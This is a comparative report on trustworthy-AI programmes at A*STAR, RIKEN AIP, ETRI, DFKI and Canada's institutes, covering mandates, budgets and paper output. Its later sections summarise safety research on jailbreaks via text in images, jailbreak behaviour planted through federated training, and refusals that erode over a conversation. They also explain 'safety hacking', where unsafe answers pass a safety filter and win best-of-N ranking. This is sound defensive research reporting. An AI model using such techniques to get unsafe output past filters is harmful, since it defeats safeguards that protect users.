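# A*STAR's trustworthy AI research compared with programmes in Japan, Korea, Germany and Canada

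## Which organisations are compared, and what each is charged to do

The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) is Singapore's lead public research agency. It says it "bridges the gap between academia and industry". Its laboratories range from the biomedical sciences to physics and engineering, and several of its AI groups study how to make systems safe and dependable. Japan, Korea, Germany and Canada have publicly backed programmes with similar aims. The best known are the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP) in Japan, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) in Korea, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Germany. Canada has three national institutes, Mila, Vector and Amii, and the research organisation CIFAR coordinates their shared work.

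The organisations differ in scope. A*STAR is a whole agency, and most of its work has little to do with AI. RIKEN AIP is one centre inside a similar agency, and DFKI works only on AI. A*STAR has far more staff than RIKEN AIP, mainly because it also employs people in other fields, such as biology. The comparison therefore needs a fixed unit from the start: a whole agency, an AI centre, or a safety programme inside a centre. It is easy to switch units partway through, because the organisations constantly do so in their own publicity.

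### Trustworthy AI, AI safety and evaluation

Trustworthy AI research aims to make AI systems robust, private, fair, explainable and safe. AI safety is a narrower field that studies how AI systems, especially highly capable general-purpose ones, can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A government evaluation body is an institute that a government has designated to test AI models for risks. It is usually called an AI safety institute or AI security institute.

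The agencies do not keep to these distinctions, and their labels can mislead, so a unit's research topics are better evidence of its field than its name. RIKEN AIP names two topics for its AI Safety and Reliability Unit, privacy and fairness, and both belong to trustworthy AI in the broad sense. Singapore AISI, the country's own evaluation body, sits in the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and defines AI safety very widely. On its *About us* page, AI safety means dealing with risks in models so that they "function as intended and meet specifications", so an unreliable spam filter would count as unsafe. The same page lists an A*STAR project on fairness testing under "Trustworthy AI" and an NTU project on fairness, robustness and toxic content in image generators under "AI Safety", although the two projects overlap a good deal.

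### A*STAR and its parts

A*STAR is a statutory board, a public body created by an Act of Parliament and supervised by a ministry. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's page *Statutory boards & departments* lists it as one of the ministry's nine boards, alongside the Economic Development Board and the tourism board. A*STAR's mission reflects its place under that ministry. According to the Singapore Government Directory, the agency advances science and technology "to further economic growth and improve lives".

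Section 6 of the *Agency for Science, Technology and Research Act 1990* charges A*STAR with fostering "world class research and development capabilities" and scientific talent. Its powers, in the text at Singapore Statutes Online, include setting up research institutes and giving money for research "to any person in the public or private sector". So A*STAR does research and may also pay others to do it. Most of the organisations it is compared with mainly do one or the other.

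The part of A*STAR nearest to a pure AI research centre is the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR), which opened in 2022. A*STAR gives its mandate as "use-inspired basic research": fundamental questions, chosen with an eye to where the answers could be of use. CFAR now has four research themes, which A*STAR calls pillars:

- Agentic Super Intelligence, on autonomous AI agents that learn and keep improving
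- AI for Transdisciplinary Science, on models that help scientists understand and predict complex phenomena
- Ethical and Trustworthy AI, on safe and transparent systems
- Optimisation in AI, on the mathematical groundwork

The third theme is the relevant one here, and its name is recent. When CFAR officially opened in December 2022, A*STAR announced three areas: artificial general intelligence, "Resilient & Safe AI" and sustainable AI. A*STAR's *Fundamental AI*, which is later, adds theory and optimisation as a fourth and keeps the safety theme. A*STAR's *Resilient & Safe AI* defines a model as safe if it keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether because an attacker has tampered with them or because the world has changed. A model is resilient if it recovers after failing. The theme covered attacks and defences, shifts in data, explainable AI and continual learning,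 in which a model keeps adapting after its first training. The present theme is described more loosely, as AI that "reasons in context, acts responsibly". The two themes need not cover the same projects, so figures from 2022 to 2026 probably do not form a continuous series.

CFAR has never held all of A*STAR's safety work, as two larger institutes, the Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R) and the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC), had their own. As late as April 2026, A*STAR was advertising for AI safety researchers at IHPC to work on subjects including hallucination, interpretability and alignment (*Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IHPC*, 2026). That advertisement is the closest A*STAR's published material on its own structure comes to AI safety in the narrow sense.

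I²R and IHPC have since merged into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), which began work on 1 July 2026. A*STAR's chairman announced the merger in a speech, *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade* (Tan, 2025), as a way to bring "data, AI and compute capabilities under one roof". All their earlier projects now carry the new institute's name, so a paper from 2025 and its sequel from late 2026 may appear to come from different places when searching by affiliation.

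IAIC organises its skills into six "chapters", one of which is Safety & Security. According to A*STAR's *Research Capabilities*, a core focus of that chapter is trustworthy AI, "including AI safety, governance frameworks, and rigorous red-teaming". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The chapter also covers tools against scams and the security of mobile networks, drones and industrial control systems. Much of that is ordinary cybersecurity, some of it done with AI, and should not be counted as trustworthy AI research. The robotics chapter also does safety work, on robots that control their force on contact. A*STAR has advertised a CFAR post in "Safe and Trustworthy AI" under IHPC, so a headcount that adds CFAR to IAIC could include the same person twice.

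The Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) opened officially in May 2024. A*STAR hosts it, but a different ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, formerly the communications ministry), steers the programme behind it. MDDI's *Online Trust and Safety Research Programme* (2024) charges CATOS with building tools that detect deepfakes and false claims, finding out what makes people susceptible to them, and testing watermarking and other ways of proving where content came from. Later that year, MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024) added hate speech and threats to personal safety. Most of this is research on harmful content, with AI used to detect it. Only part of it, such as watermarking the output of generative models, concerns making AI itself trustworthy, so any comparison should list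 CATOS separately from A*STAR's AI safety work.

### Two Asian counterparts, RIKEN AIP and ETRI

RIKEN is Japan's large public institute for the natural sciences. It is legally a National Research and Development Institute under the minister for education and science. The *Act on RIKEN, National Research and Development Institute* (2002), available at Japanese Law Translation, states its purpose as "to raise the standard of science and technology". Unlike A*STAR's mission, this statement does not mention economic growth. In the translated version of 2014, the Act lists RIKEN's operations as doing research, spreading the results, sharing its facilities and training people. The list does not include grants to outside researchers.

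RIKEN AIP began in April 2016 with a subsidy from the education and science ministry for a national project on AI, big data and cybersecurity (RIKEN AIP, 2025). For its first decade it had three groups, one of them devoted to AI in society, and the centre's tasks included ethics and law (*About AIP*, earlier version). By April 2026 it had reorganised into a Mathematical Intelligence Group, a Domain Intelligence Group for AI in the sciences, and a Physical Intelligence Group for robots and other systems that act in the world (*About AIP*, current version). None of these directly succeeds the old society group. The Mathematical Intelligence Group now covers safety, and its task is to improve "the reliability, interpretability, and safety of AI" by working out why machine learning behaves as it does.

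This is basic research in a stricter sense than CFAR's. It is also hard to say which of it belongs to the safety programme, since the centre's stated aim of "establishing the mathematical foundations of trustworthy AI" could cover almost anything in the mathematical group, even pure number theory. A narrower definition includes the AI Safety and Reliability Unit, one of seventeen teams and units in that group, and the teams whose work clearly bears on trust. Two of these teams are also in the mathematical group. One measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and the other studies fair ways to share out resources. But the Explainable AI Team belongs to the Physical Intelligence Group, and a team working on interpretable language processing belongs to the Domain Intelligence Group. RIKEN AIP also has an AI Security and Privacy Team. Treating the mathematical group as the safety programme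 would therefore include unrelated work and leave out relevant teams.

Korea's ETRI, founded in 1976, is a government-funded institute under the National Research Council of Science and Technology, which answers to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It focuses on industrial technology, as its organisation chart shows. The chart lists two AI laboratories alongside others for telecommunications and the metaverse, and a division for technology commercialisation. ETRI's closest counterpart at A*STAR is the former I²R, and therefore now IAIC.

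The same chart lists Korea's AI Safety Institute, the government's evaluation body, as a unit of ETRI. A*STAR has no equivalent unit. Korea's AI Basic Act (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026) also gives the institute a basis in law, in an article devoted to it. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* shows three working sections, one for policy and international ties, one for risk frameworks and evaluation, and one for research. The first aim in its *AISI Career* is to "take the lead in AI safety policy", which is more a government's job than a laboratory's. Only the research section looks much like a research group at CFAR or RIKEN AIP. ETRI's work on trust also includes international standards for testing AI systems, which a count limited to the safety institute could miss.

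### A company in Germany, a network in Canada

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit company whose shareholders include universities and industrial firms. It is the only organisation here in which private companies hold a stake. No single ministry runs it, and its income comes largely from research projects for public and private clients.

DFKI's unit for trust is the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, or CERTAIN. CERTAIN is a consortium of several partners but is also "legally part of DFKI", which complicates comparison because a result from a partner outside DFKI should be credited to CERTAIN but not to DFKI. Its mandate, the most specific among the organisations compared, is to provide "guarantees for and certification of AI systems". A guarantee in this sense is a demonstrated limit on what a system will do, and certification is a formal finding that a system meets set requirements,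 of the kind a regulator or buyer could rely on. Besides doing research, CERTAIN therefore works with standards bodies on certification requirements and trust labels. Most of its people study trustworthy AI in the broad sense, which covers explanation, causal reasoning, ethics and self-driving cars. At least one member of its executive board, Patrick Schramowski, works on AI safety, studying how to obtain quantitative guarantees that general-purpose autonomous systems will avoid harmful behaviour.

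Canada has three institutes to put in the table rather than a single organisation. Mila in Montréal grew out of a university group that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in 1993. Amii in Edmonton dates from 2002 and the Vector Institute in Toronto from 2017. All three are independent non-profits with close ties to nearby universities, where many of their leading researchers are professors. Papers from Mila are therefore very often also from the Université de Montréal or McGill. A*STAR's researchers, by contrast, are typically its own employees.

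CIFAR, a registered charity with federal and provincial support, runs both the national AI strategy that links Mila, Amii and Vector and the country's AI safety research programme. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) said CIFAR would steer the safety programme in close collaboration with Mila, Amii and Vector, as one part of the new institute. The programme's purpose was to "build a focused research community on AI safety across Canada". CIFAR's mandate is therefore to fund and convene university researchers, which it can do without a laboratory. Brooks's first example of existing Canadian AI safety research is the detection of AI-generated disinformation, which CATOS handles in Singapore. Counting this work for Canada but not for A*STAR would bias the comparison.

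The same announcement assigned a second, government-directed strand of research to the National Research Council of Canada (NRC). Like A*STAR, the NRC is a public research agency with its own laboratories, so it is the natural Canadian counterpart to A*STAR as a whole, although people compare A*STAR with Mila because Mila is famous.

### Matching the units

CFAR and RIKEN AIP are the most similar pair, since both are centres for basic AI research inside a public agency, but they differ in scale. RIKEN AIP has nearly forty teams and units, some working on genetics or astronomy. The other comparisons need more care.

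| Singapore | Counterpart | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| A*STAR, whole agency | RIKEN, whole institute | Fair. Both are public and cover many sciences, but A*STAR has an economic mission and may fund others. |
| A*STAR, whole agency | National Research Council of Canada | Fair, and much closer than any of the three AI institutes. |
| CFAR | RIKEN AIP | Good on mandate. RIKEN AIP has a wider range of subjects. |
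| IAIC | ETRI | Fair. Both do applied computing research, but ETRI also contains a government evaluation body. |
| IAIC | DFKI | Fair. Both are applied, but DFKI is a company with private shareholders. |
| CFAR's Ethical and Trustworthy AI theme | RIKEN AIP's AI Safety and Reliability Unit, plus its teams on explanation, security and privacy | Fair, once the scattered Japanese teams are put together. |
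| CFAR's theme plus the trustworthy AI part of IAIC's Safety & Security chapter | CERTAIN | Fair. CERTAIN includes partners outside DFKI and has certification as a goal. |
| Trustworthy AI part of IAIC's Safety & Security chapter | Korea AI Safety Institute | Poor. The Korean unit also makes policy and evaluates AI for the state. |
| CFAR | Mila, Vector and Amii together | Poor. One centre of a state agency faces three independent non-profits full of university professors. |
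| CFAR's Ethical and Trustworthy AI theme | CIFAR's AI safety research programme | Poor. One does research, the other mostly pays for it. |
| CATOS | No single unit | Poor. Canada counts some of the same work as AI safety. |

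## How to compare what they spend on trustworthy AI

Public money reaches these organisations as block grants, multi-year programmes and one-year project awards, in five currencies, so the published sums cannot go straight into a table. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Find the smallest budget line that names trust or safety and pays for the unit in question.
2. Note who pays, who receives the money and for which years.
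3. Divide the total by the number of years.
4. Convert each currency at one stated rate, with all the rates from around the same date.
5. Leave a gap where the sum or the period is missing.

The last step is the hardest to follow because a table with gaps looks unfinished. But if you fill a gap with a guess, readers will assume it is as reliable as the published figure in the next row.

### Singapore and its two S$50 million grants

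CATOS, the online safety centre that A*STAR hosts, is the simplest case. Thian's *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)* reported that the government is investing S$50 million in it over five years, which averages S$10 million a year. In January 2026 S$1 billion was worth about US$779 million, according to Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). At that rate CATOS receives US$7.8 million a year. At the time of the launch, Thian converted the whole grant to US$37 million, or US$7.4 million a year. The difference of about 5% is due entirely to the exchange rate.

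This is the only A*STAR figure that is easy to get, and the money mostly funds work on harmful content. CFAR's Ethical and Trustworthy AI theme and IAIC's trustworthy AI work matter more to the comparison, but neither has a known public budget.

Singapore's new national funding does not show how much A*STAR will spend on trustworthy AI. The government will put over S$1 billion into public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). MDDI named responsible AI as one of four priorities for new research centres, but announced no sum for it and no share for A*STAR. MDDI called the investment "additional", but the money comes from Singapore's two existing five-year research plans, as JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* explains. Adding it to those plans' totals would count it twice.

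The Digital Trust Centre, Singapore's designated AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), also has a S$50 million grant from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which should not be counted in A*STAR's budget. The grant started on 1 October 2022, but Singapore AISI gives no end date, so a yearly figure can't be calculated. The grant also pays for researcher training and tools for sharing data safely, so only part of it is for AI safety.

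### Japan and Korea

In Japan, "AIP" refers to both an education ministry project and the RIKEN centre it funds, and their budgets are very different. The project has ¥12.2 billion for fiscal year 2026, of which ¥2.7 billion is for the centre, slightly less than the year before, according to an overview by the ministry (MEXT), *今後の情報科学技術分野の取組方針について* (2026). Nearly all the rest goes to other researchers through the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a funding agency separate from RIKEN. At the December 2025 rate of US$6.34 billion to ¥1 trillion, given in Çelebi's *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (2025), the whole project receives US$77.3 million and the centre US$17.1 million. The centre's figure is partly an estimate, because the ministry works out how much of RIKEN's general operating grant goes to AI.

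A budget for the centre's AI Safety and Reliability Unit would be a better match for A*STAR's safety theme, but none is known. *理研AIPセンター10年の振り返りと今後の方向性*, by the centre's director, 杉山 (2026), shows the unit on the organisation chart but gives no budget for it. Dividing the ¥2.7 billion equally among the teams would be a guess, as a robotics team and a theory team are unlikely to cost the same. Dividing it by headcount would be worse, because the centre's headcounts include visiting researchers and students, and other institutions presumably pay many of them. MEXT counted 683 people at the centre in December 2025, which would leave about US$25,000 for each, including equipment.

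Japan does have a budget line that explicitly covers AI reliability. In fiscal 2026 MEXT is giving the National Institute of Informatics ¥0.8 billion for research on making generative AI transparent and reliable. A supplementary budget for the previous year added ¥4.7 billion, so a table of only ordinary annual budgets would miss most of the money. But none of it goes to RIKEN, and some of it pays for building the models that the researchers study.

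Korea's figure is the easiest to interpret because it covers one year and one recipient with safety in its name. The country's AI Safety Institute has ₩8.9 billion for 2026, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea. The figure came from the office of a lawmaker who wants the institute to have a budget independent of its parent, ETRI. It equals US$5.9 million at 1,500 won to the US dollar and US$6.8 million at 1,300 won, somewhat less than the CATOS figure at either rate. The money also has to cover the institute's policy work and testing.

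The same office put the British institute's budget at about ₩121.6 billion and the American one's at about ₩23.2 billion. For Japan it gave over ₩80 billion after a supplementary budget. The Japanese figure is for AI safety evaluation and does not belong under RIKEN AIP.

### Germany and Canada

No public budget is known for CERTAIN, or for DFKI's trustworthy AI research as a whole. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes several projects but doesn't give their costs. The nearest figure is for MISSION KI, a national initiative whose work included developing a voluntary quality standard for AI. According to acatech's *MISSION KI*, the federal digital ministry funded it with €32.5 million from May 2023 to December 2025, an average of €12.2 million a year over 32 months.

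Even this figure is only an upper limit on spending on trustworthy AI, which was one of the initiative's three pillars, alongside data sharing and support for start-ups. The national engineering academy, acatech, led the initiative and does not publish a split on that page. DFKI took part by building testing tools and running a centre in Kaiserslautern. Because DFKI reported the grant on its own website, rounded to €32 million, someone searching quickly for DFKI's funding could easily credit it with the whole sum by mistake.

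Canada has many small published figures, which are hard to add up. In 2024 the federal government announced C$50 million for AI safety, and later a C$27 million contribution to CIFAR for the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Brooks reported both sums without giving the period they cover. C$27 million would be C$9 million a year over three years but C$5.4 million a year over five, too wide a range for a table. The C$27 million is probably part of the C$50 million, since the CIFAR programme is one component of the institute. If so, a total of C$77 million would count the C$27 million twice.

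It is easier to tell which years the individual grants cover. CIFAR awarded ten projects C$100,000 each for one year, or C$1 million in total (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). It then committed another C$1 million to the AI Alignment Project, a funding coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Four Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That comes to C$660,000 in the first year, which is the figure to use, and C$1.32 million over two years if all four continue. Neither total matches the C$1 million CIFAR announced.

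*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports that eight more projects shared over C$1 million in March 2026. All these awards total roughly C$3 million, far below C$27 million. CIFAR also funds research networks under the programme, so the difference does not show that money went unspent.

Canada's new national AI strategy, from June 2026, includes C$50 million for the institute out of a total of C$2.3 billion, according to *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026). The 2024 figure was also C$50 million. Neither that article nor BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* makes clear whether the new money is in addition to the earlier sum, so a careful table would list the two amounts separately.

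### Yearly sums and gaps

The table converts Singapore dollars and yen at the two rates above, which are about a month apart. It leaves won and euros unconverted because the reports with those figures give no dollar value. A full conversion should use January 2026 rates from a single central bank for every currency.

| Budget line | Published sum | Per year | US$ per year | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
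| A*STAR: trustworthy AI at CFAR and IAIC | None known | Gap | Gap | |
| A*STAR: CATOS | S$50m over five years | S$10m | 7.8m | Mostly online safety |
| Digital Trust Centre | S$50m from October 2022 | Gap | Gap | Not A*STAR's; no end date |
| RIKEN AIP, whole centre | ¥2.7bn, fiscal 2026 | ¥2.7bn | 17.1m | Covers all the centre's AI research |
| RIKEN AIP: AI Safety and Reliability Unit | None known | Gap | Gap | |
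| Japan's National Institute of Informatics: reliable generative AI | ¥0.8bn, fiscal 2026 | ¥0.8bn | 5.1m | Not RIKEN's; leaves out ¥4.7bn of supplementary money |
| ETRI: Korea AI Safety Institute | ₩8.9bn, 2026 | ₩8.9bn | Not converted | Includes policy and testing |
| DFKI and CERTAIN: trustworthy AI | None known | Gap | Gap | |
| MISSION KI | €32.5m over 32 months | €12.2m | Not converted | Led by acatech; ended in 2025; trust is one of three pillars |
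| CIFAR: AI safety research programme | C$27m | Gap | Gap | No period given |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2026 strategy | C$50m | Gap | Gap | No period given; may overlap with 2024 money |

No two completed rows cover the same kind of work, so we cannot use public figures to rank the countries by trustworthy AI spending.

### Mistakes that change the result

The budget of a parent organisation is not a reliable substitute for a missing figure on trustworthy AI. RIKEN AIP's US$17.1 million is more than twice the figure for CATOS, but this does not show that Japan spends twice as much as Singapore on trustworthy AI, because neither sum is a budget for trustworthy AI. Using A*STAR's entire budget would instead overstate Singapore's spending relative to Japan's.

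Including general AI funding distorts the comparison more. CIFAR administers C$162.2 million for research chairs, which help universities pay professors and their laboratories. That is six times the C$27 million for safety research, and the chairs cover every branch of AI. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that the last C$24 million went to 42 people, including David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety, and a biologist. An analyst could count only the safety researchers' chairs. The average in that batch is about C$114,000 per person per year over five years, but individual awards may differ. The new strategy, which CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed, is due to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, which will also increase the potential error.

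Safety may be only a small part of a general AI budget, as it is in Korea. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), an article in the newspaper ETNews, reports that the science ministry plans to spend ₩27.4 billion on AI safety and trust in 2027 and ₩6.149 trillion, 224 times as much, on performance and infrastructure. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to one. The safety budget would still rise by 36% over 2026. The larger budget includes ₩3.85 trillion for servers with graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Without that purchase the ratio would be about 84 to one, so it reflects the price of hardware as well as the ministry's priorities. The ₩27.4 billion covers the whole ministry and its categories include safety evaluation, so it probably overlaps with the AI Safety Institute's budget.

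National totals change for similar reasons. Japan's AI budget rose from ¥196.9 billion to ¥502.7 billion in fiscal 2026, while RIKEN AIP's allocation fell from ¥2.8 billion to ¥2.7 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. A new programme for AI models that can work with robots accounts for ¥387.3 billion of the 2026 total.

Double counting is easiest in Canada. The federal innovation department funds the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR runs the institute's research programme, and CIFAR's grants go to researchers at universities and at Mila, Vector or Amii. An analyst who adds up the budgets of all these bodies may count the same C$100,000 four times. A British total for the international coalition might also include the C$1 million for the alignment project. Counting money only where researchers spend it avoids double counting, but often only the funder's figure is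 public. In that case the table should name the funder and leave the recipients' rows empty.

An analyst who leaves CATOS out of Singapore's total also has to leave online safety out of the other countries' totals. Two of CIFAR's first ten grants, worth C$200,000, were for projects against misinformation and are easy to subtract. Korea's ₩27.4 billion includes work on deepfakes, but this part cannot be subtracted because the published figures do not show how much it received.

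## What safety research each has produced

Research output is easier to find than budgets because the organisations announce most of it themselves. It consists of papers, standards, test tools and funded projects, and an analyst should list each kind separately. Papers report results, while standards set out how other people should do something and may matter a great deal even if they contain no new science. A test tool is worth little until someone outside the laboratory uses it, and a funded project is only a plan until it produces results.

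The analyst should also distinguish research on robustness, privacy or fairness in AI systems generally from research on the risks of highly capable models. A sticker that makes a car's cameras misjudge distance is a robustness problem that would exist without language models. A model that hides its aims from its users is a risk of highly capable models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, fall in between because the harm they can do grows with the model's abilities.

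### What a paper count measures

RIKEN AIP (2025) lists 46 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and A*STAR CFAR's *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025* lists 14. These totals do not measure safety research, because RIKEN AIP's papers cover all of machine learning and include a dataset for assessing disaster damage from above and an artwork in which motors press the keys of a saxophone. Even as a measure of general research, the comparison varies by conference. At AAAI-26, another large conference, RIKEN AIP had nine papers (*Current Activities*, 2026) and CFAR had 13 (*13 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26*).

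A simple rule gives a better comparison. Count a paper as trustworthy AI if its title refers to any of these:

- the safety, privacy or fairness of an AI system, or explanations of its decisions
- attacks on models, or defences against them
- watermarking, or unlearning (making a model forget chosen data)
- alignment (making a model act as people intend), including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the score that it learns from

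The table applies the rule to NeurIPS 2025 and to ICML 2026, a similar conference, using the lists in RIKEN AIP (2026) and A*STAR CFAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*.

| Conference | RIKEN AIP | CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4 of 46 (9%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| ICML 2026 | 7 of 43 (16%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |

The rule still needs some judgement. One RIKEN AIP title contains the word "misalignment" but concerns phase retrieval, a signal-processing problem, and a CFAR paper on fair division is about sharing out goods, so neither counts. A paper's subject also isn't always clear from its title. CFAR prints a short summary of each paper, but RIKEN AIP doesn't. The summary of CFAR's *OBJVanish* describes an attack on vehicles' laser-based object detectors. Adding this paper would raise CFAR's share at ICML to 18%, slightly above RIKEN AIP's, so the two centres are about level there. CFAR's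 large lead at NeurIPS is based on five papers.

Only seven of the 20 papers in the table, five from RIKEN AIP and two from CFAR, are about whether a model follows human preferences or gives unsafe answers. A third CFAR paper has "SuperAlignment" in its title, a word usually associated with controlling systems smarter than people, but it is about robustness in models that process images and text. No title in the four lists mentions deception, loss of human control or help with making weapons.

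Credit is also hard to assign. Both ICML lists include the same paper on training models to reason, under different titles, so a count by title would include it twice. Its first author is affiliated with both centres. RIKEN AIP's NeurIPS list includes a paper on an attack against GPT-4.5 and other OpenAI models, but only one of its five authors is from RIKEN AIP.

### A*STAR's attacks, defences and bias tests

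Several CFAR papers study attacks on computer vision systems, which is robustness research in the general sense. *DepthVanish*, for example, presents an attack on stereo depth systems, which judge distance by comparing images from two cameras. Printed patches that only repeat a texture fail to fool these systems in the real world. The researchers added stripes of empty space and adjusted them together with the texture, producing patches that misled leading systems.

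CFAR's recent work on language models is closer to AI safety. *TypoCD*, summarised in CFAR's *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026*, defends models that read images against typographic attacks, in which someone puts misleading words into a picture, such as a "toy" label on a real gun. The model chooses each word of its answer by scoring the candidates. *TypoCD* removes the visible attack text, works out how far that text had shifted the scores, and subtracts the shift. It requires no retraining, and with a short addition to the prompt it also blocks many jailbreaks that use text in images.

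*Ghost in the Cloud*, listed in A*STAR CFAR's *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026*, deals with federated training, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. A single malicious participant could plant jailbreak behaviour in that model. CFAR's two ICML papers on unsafe answers look for failures that arise when models are in use. One red-teams language models that search the web, because searching can introduce risks that tests of the model alone would miss. The other tracks safety behaviour through a conversation, since a model may refuse a request at first and grant it several turns later.

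CFAR has also tested language models for bias in hiring. Researchers including Nancy Chen, who leads its ethical and trustworthy AI group, generated 4,100 variants from 100 neutral résumés. The variants were anonymous but contained small social and cultural clues to one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The researchers had 18 language models either compare candidates directly or score them for a shortlist. The models inferred ethnicity and gender from details irrelevant to the job, and their choices differed systematically between groups. So an employer in Singapore can't make AI screening fair just by deleting names. This useful result concerns systems that companies can already buy and has no direct bearing on catastrophic risk.

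None of CFAR's papers at NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026, ICML 2026 or EMNLP 2026 is about tracing the source of deepfakes. The closest, *Mask Image Watermarking*, is about marking images so that people can identify them later. Deepfakes are mainly a subject for CATOS.

A*STAR's funded projects are broader than CFAR's papers. On the page *project*, A*STAR researcher Liangli Zhen lists a 2024–2027 grant for safeguarding foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and a 2023–2026 grant for making AI in self-driving vehicles robust and secure.

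### RIKEN AIP and safety hacking

RIKEN AIP's AI Security and Privacy Team studies attacks on models, such as poisoning their training data or recovering private data from them, and how to prevent these attacks. Its leader, Jun Sakuma, also runs a university laboratory that shares researchers with the team. Sakuma Lab lists a 2024–2029 project on red-teaming language models for misalignment. The Japan Science and Technology Agency funds the project, so an analyst who looked only at RIKEN AIP's budget would probably miss it.

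In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (August 2026), Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto examined constrained best-of-N sampling, a common way of getting better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, and a safety filter, itself a trained model, discards those that look unsafe. A reward model then scores the rest, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

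The filter makes mistakes, and an unsafe answer that gets through may receive the highest score. The researchers call this safety hacking. Suppose that each answer has a probability p of being unsafe, passing the filter and scoring higher than any safe answer could. The chance that the system returns an unsafe answer is then at least:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, this comes to about 63% for N = 100 and over 99% for N = 500. A filter can therefore be very accurate on average and still fail almost every time, if the system generates enough answers and the reward model gives high scores to the ones the filter wrongly passes.

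The researchers first ran a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe answers that passed as for the safe ones, so a few unsafe answers got very high scores. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192.

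With real language models the effect was much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark judged whether the returned ones were safe. With a reward model called Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both used the same answers and filter, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. At N = 256, an unsafe answer outranked an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate.

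Wachi and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, which is to choose among the accepted answers at random while giving better ones somewhat higher odds. Let κ be the unsafe share of the accepted answers, and let C measure how far the method departs from a purely random choice, for which C = 1. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most:

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

For κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%, however large N is. But the method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter lets through. With Skywork, it did worse than ordinary best-of-N, returning unsafe answers 8.7% of the time.

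RIKEN AIP deserves only part of the credit for this paper. Akifumi Wachi and Takumi Tanabe work at LY Corporation, the Japanese internet company behind the messaging app LINE, and Youhei Akimoto works at both the University of Tsukuba and RIKEN AIP. LY Corporation lists seven trustworthy AI papers with RIKEN AIP co-authors since February 2025. An analyst can give each organisation full credit for a joint paper or divide the credit by author, but has to use the same method for A*STAR.

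### Standards and certification in Korea and Germany

ETRI's most distinctive contribution is a procedure for testing AI, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. ETRI researcher Jeon Jong Hong proposed it and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist. The International Organization for Standardization established it in November 2025, after five years of work. It is a technical specification, which requires less agreement than a full standard, although ETRI calls it an international standard.

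The specification grew out of two projects on medical AI devices and adapts existing rules for testing software. Testers first identify what could go wrong with a system, then put the most effort into the most important risks. They check whether the training data is accurate, complete and representative, and whether the trained model performs acceptably in its intended use. Bias testing looks for unfair results for groups defined by characteristics such as gender, race or age. Adversarial testing uses inputs designed to fool the model. Drift testing continues after deployment because a model's performance can decline as conditions change, such as when a hospital changes the scanners that produce the images the model reads.

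These tests apply to almost any AI system and are not specific to highly capable models. ETRI is also leading a red-teaming standard with a target date of December 2027, and several generations of language models will probably be released before it is published. Another document in the series will cover AI that generates text.

In Germany, CERTAIN (2025) distinguishes four types of guarantee, and demonstrated each at that year's Hannover trade fair:

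- **By design:** Developers build in safety and fairness from the start. The demonstration checked the content of training data before a model learned from it.
- **Through tools:** Systematic tests check that AI is reliable and robust. The demonstration checked whether the output of generative AI was acceptable.
- **Through insight:** Simulations and visualisations show how a system reaches critical decisions.
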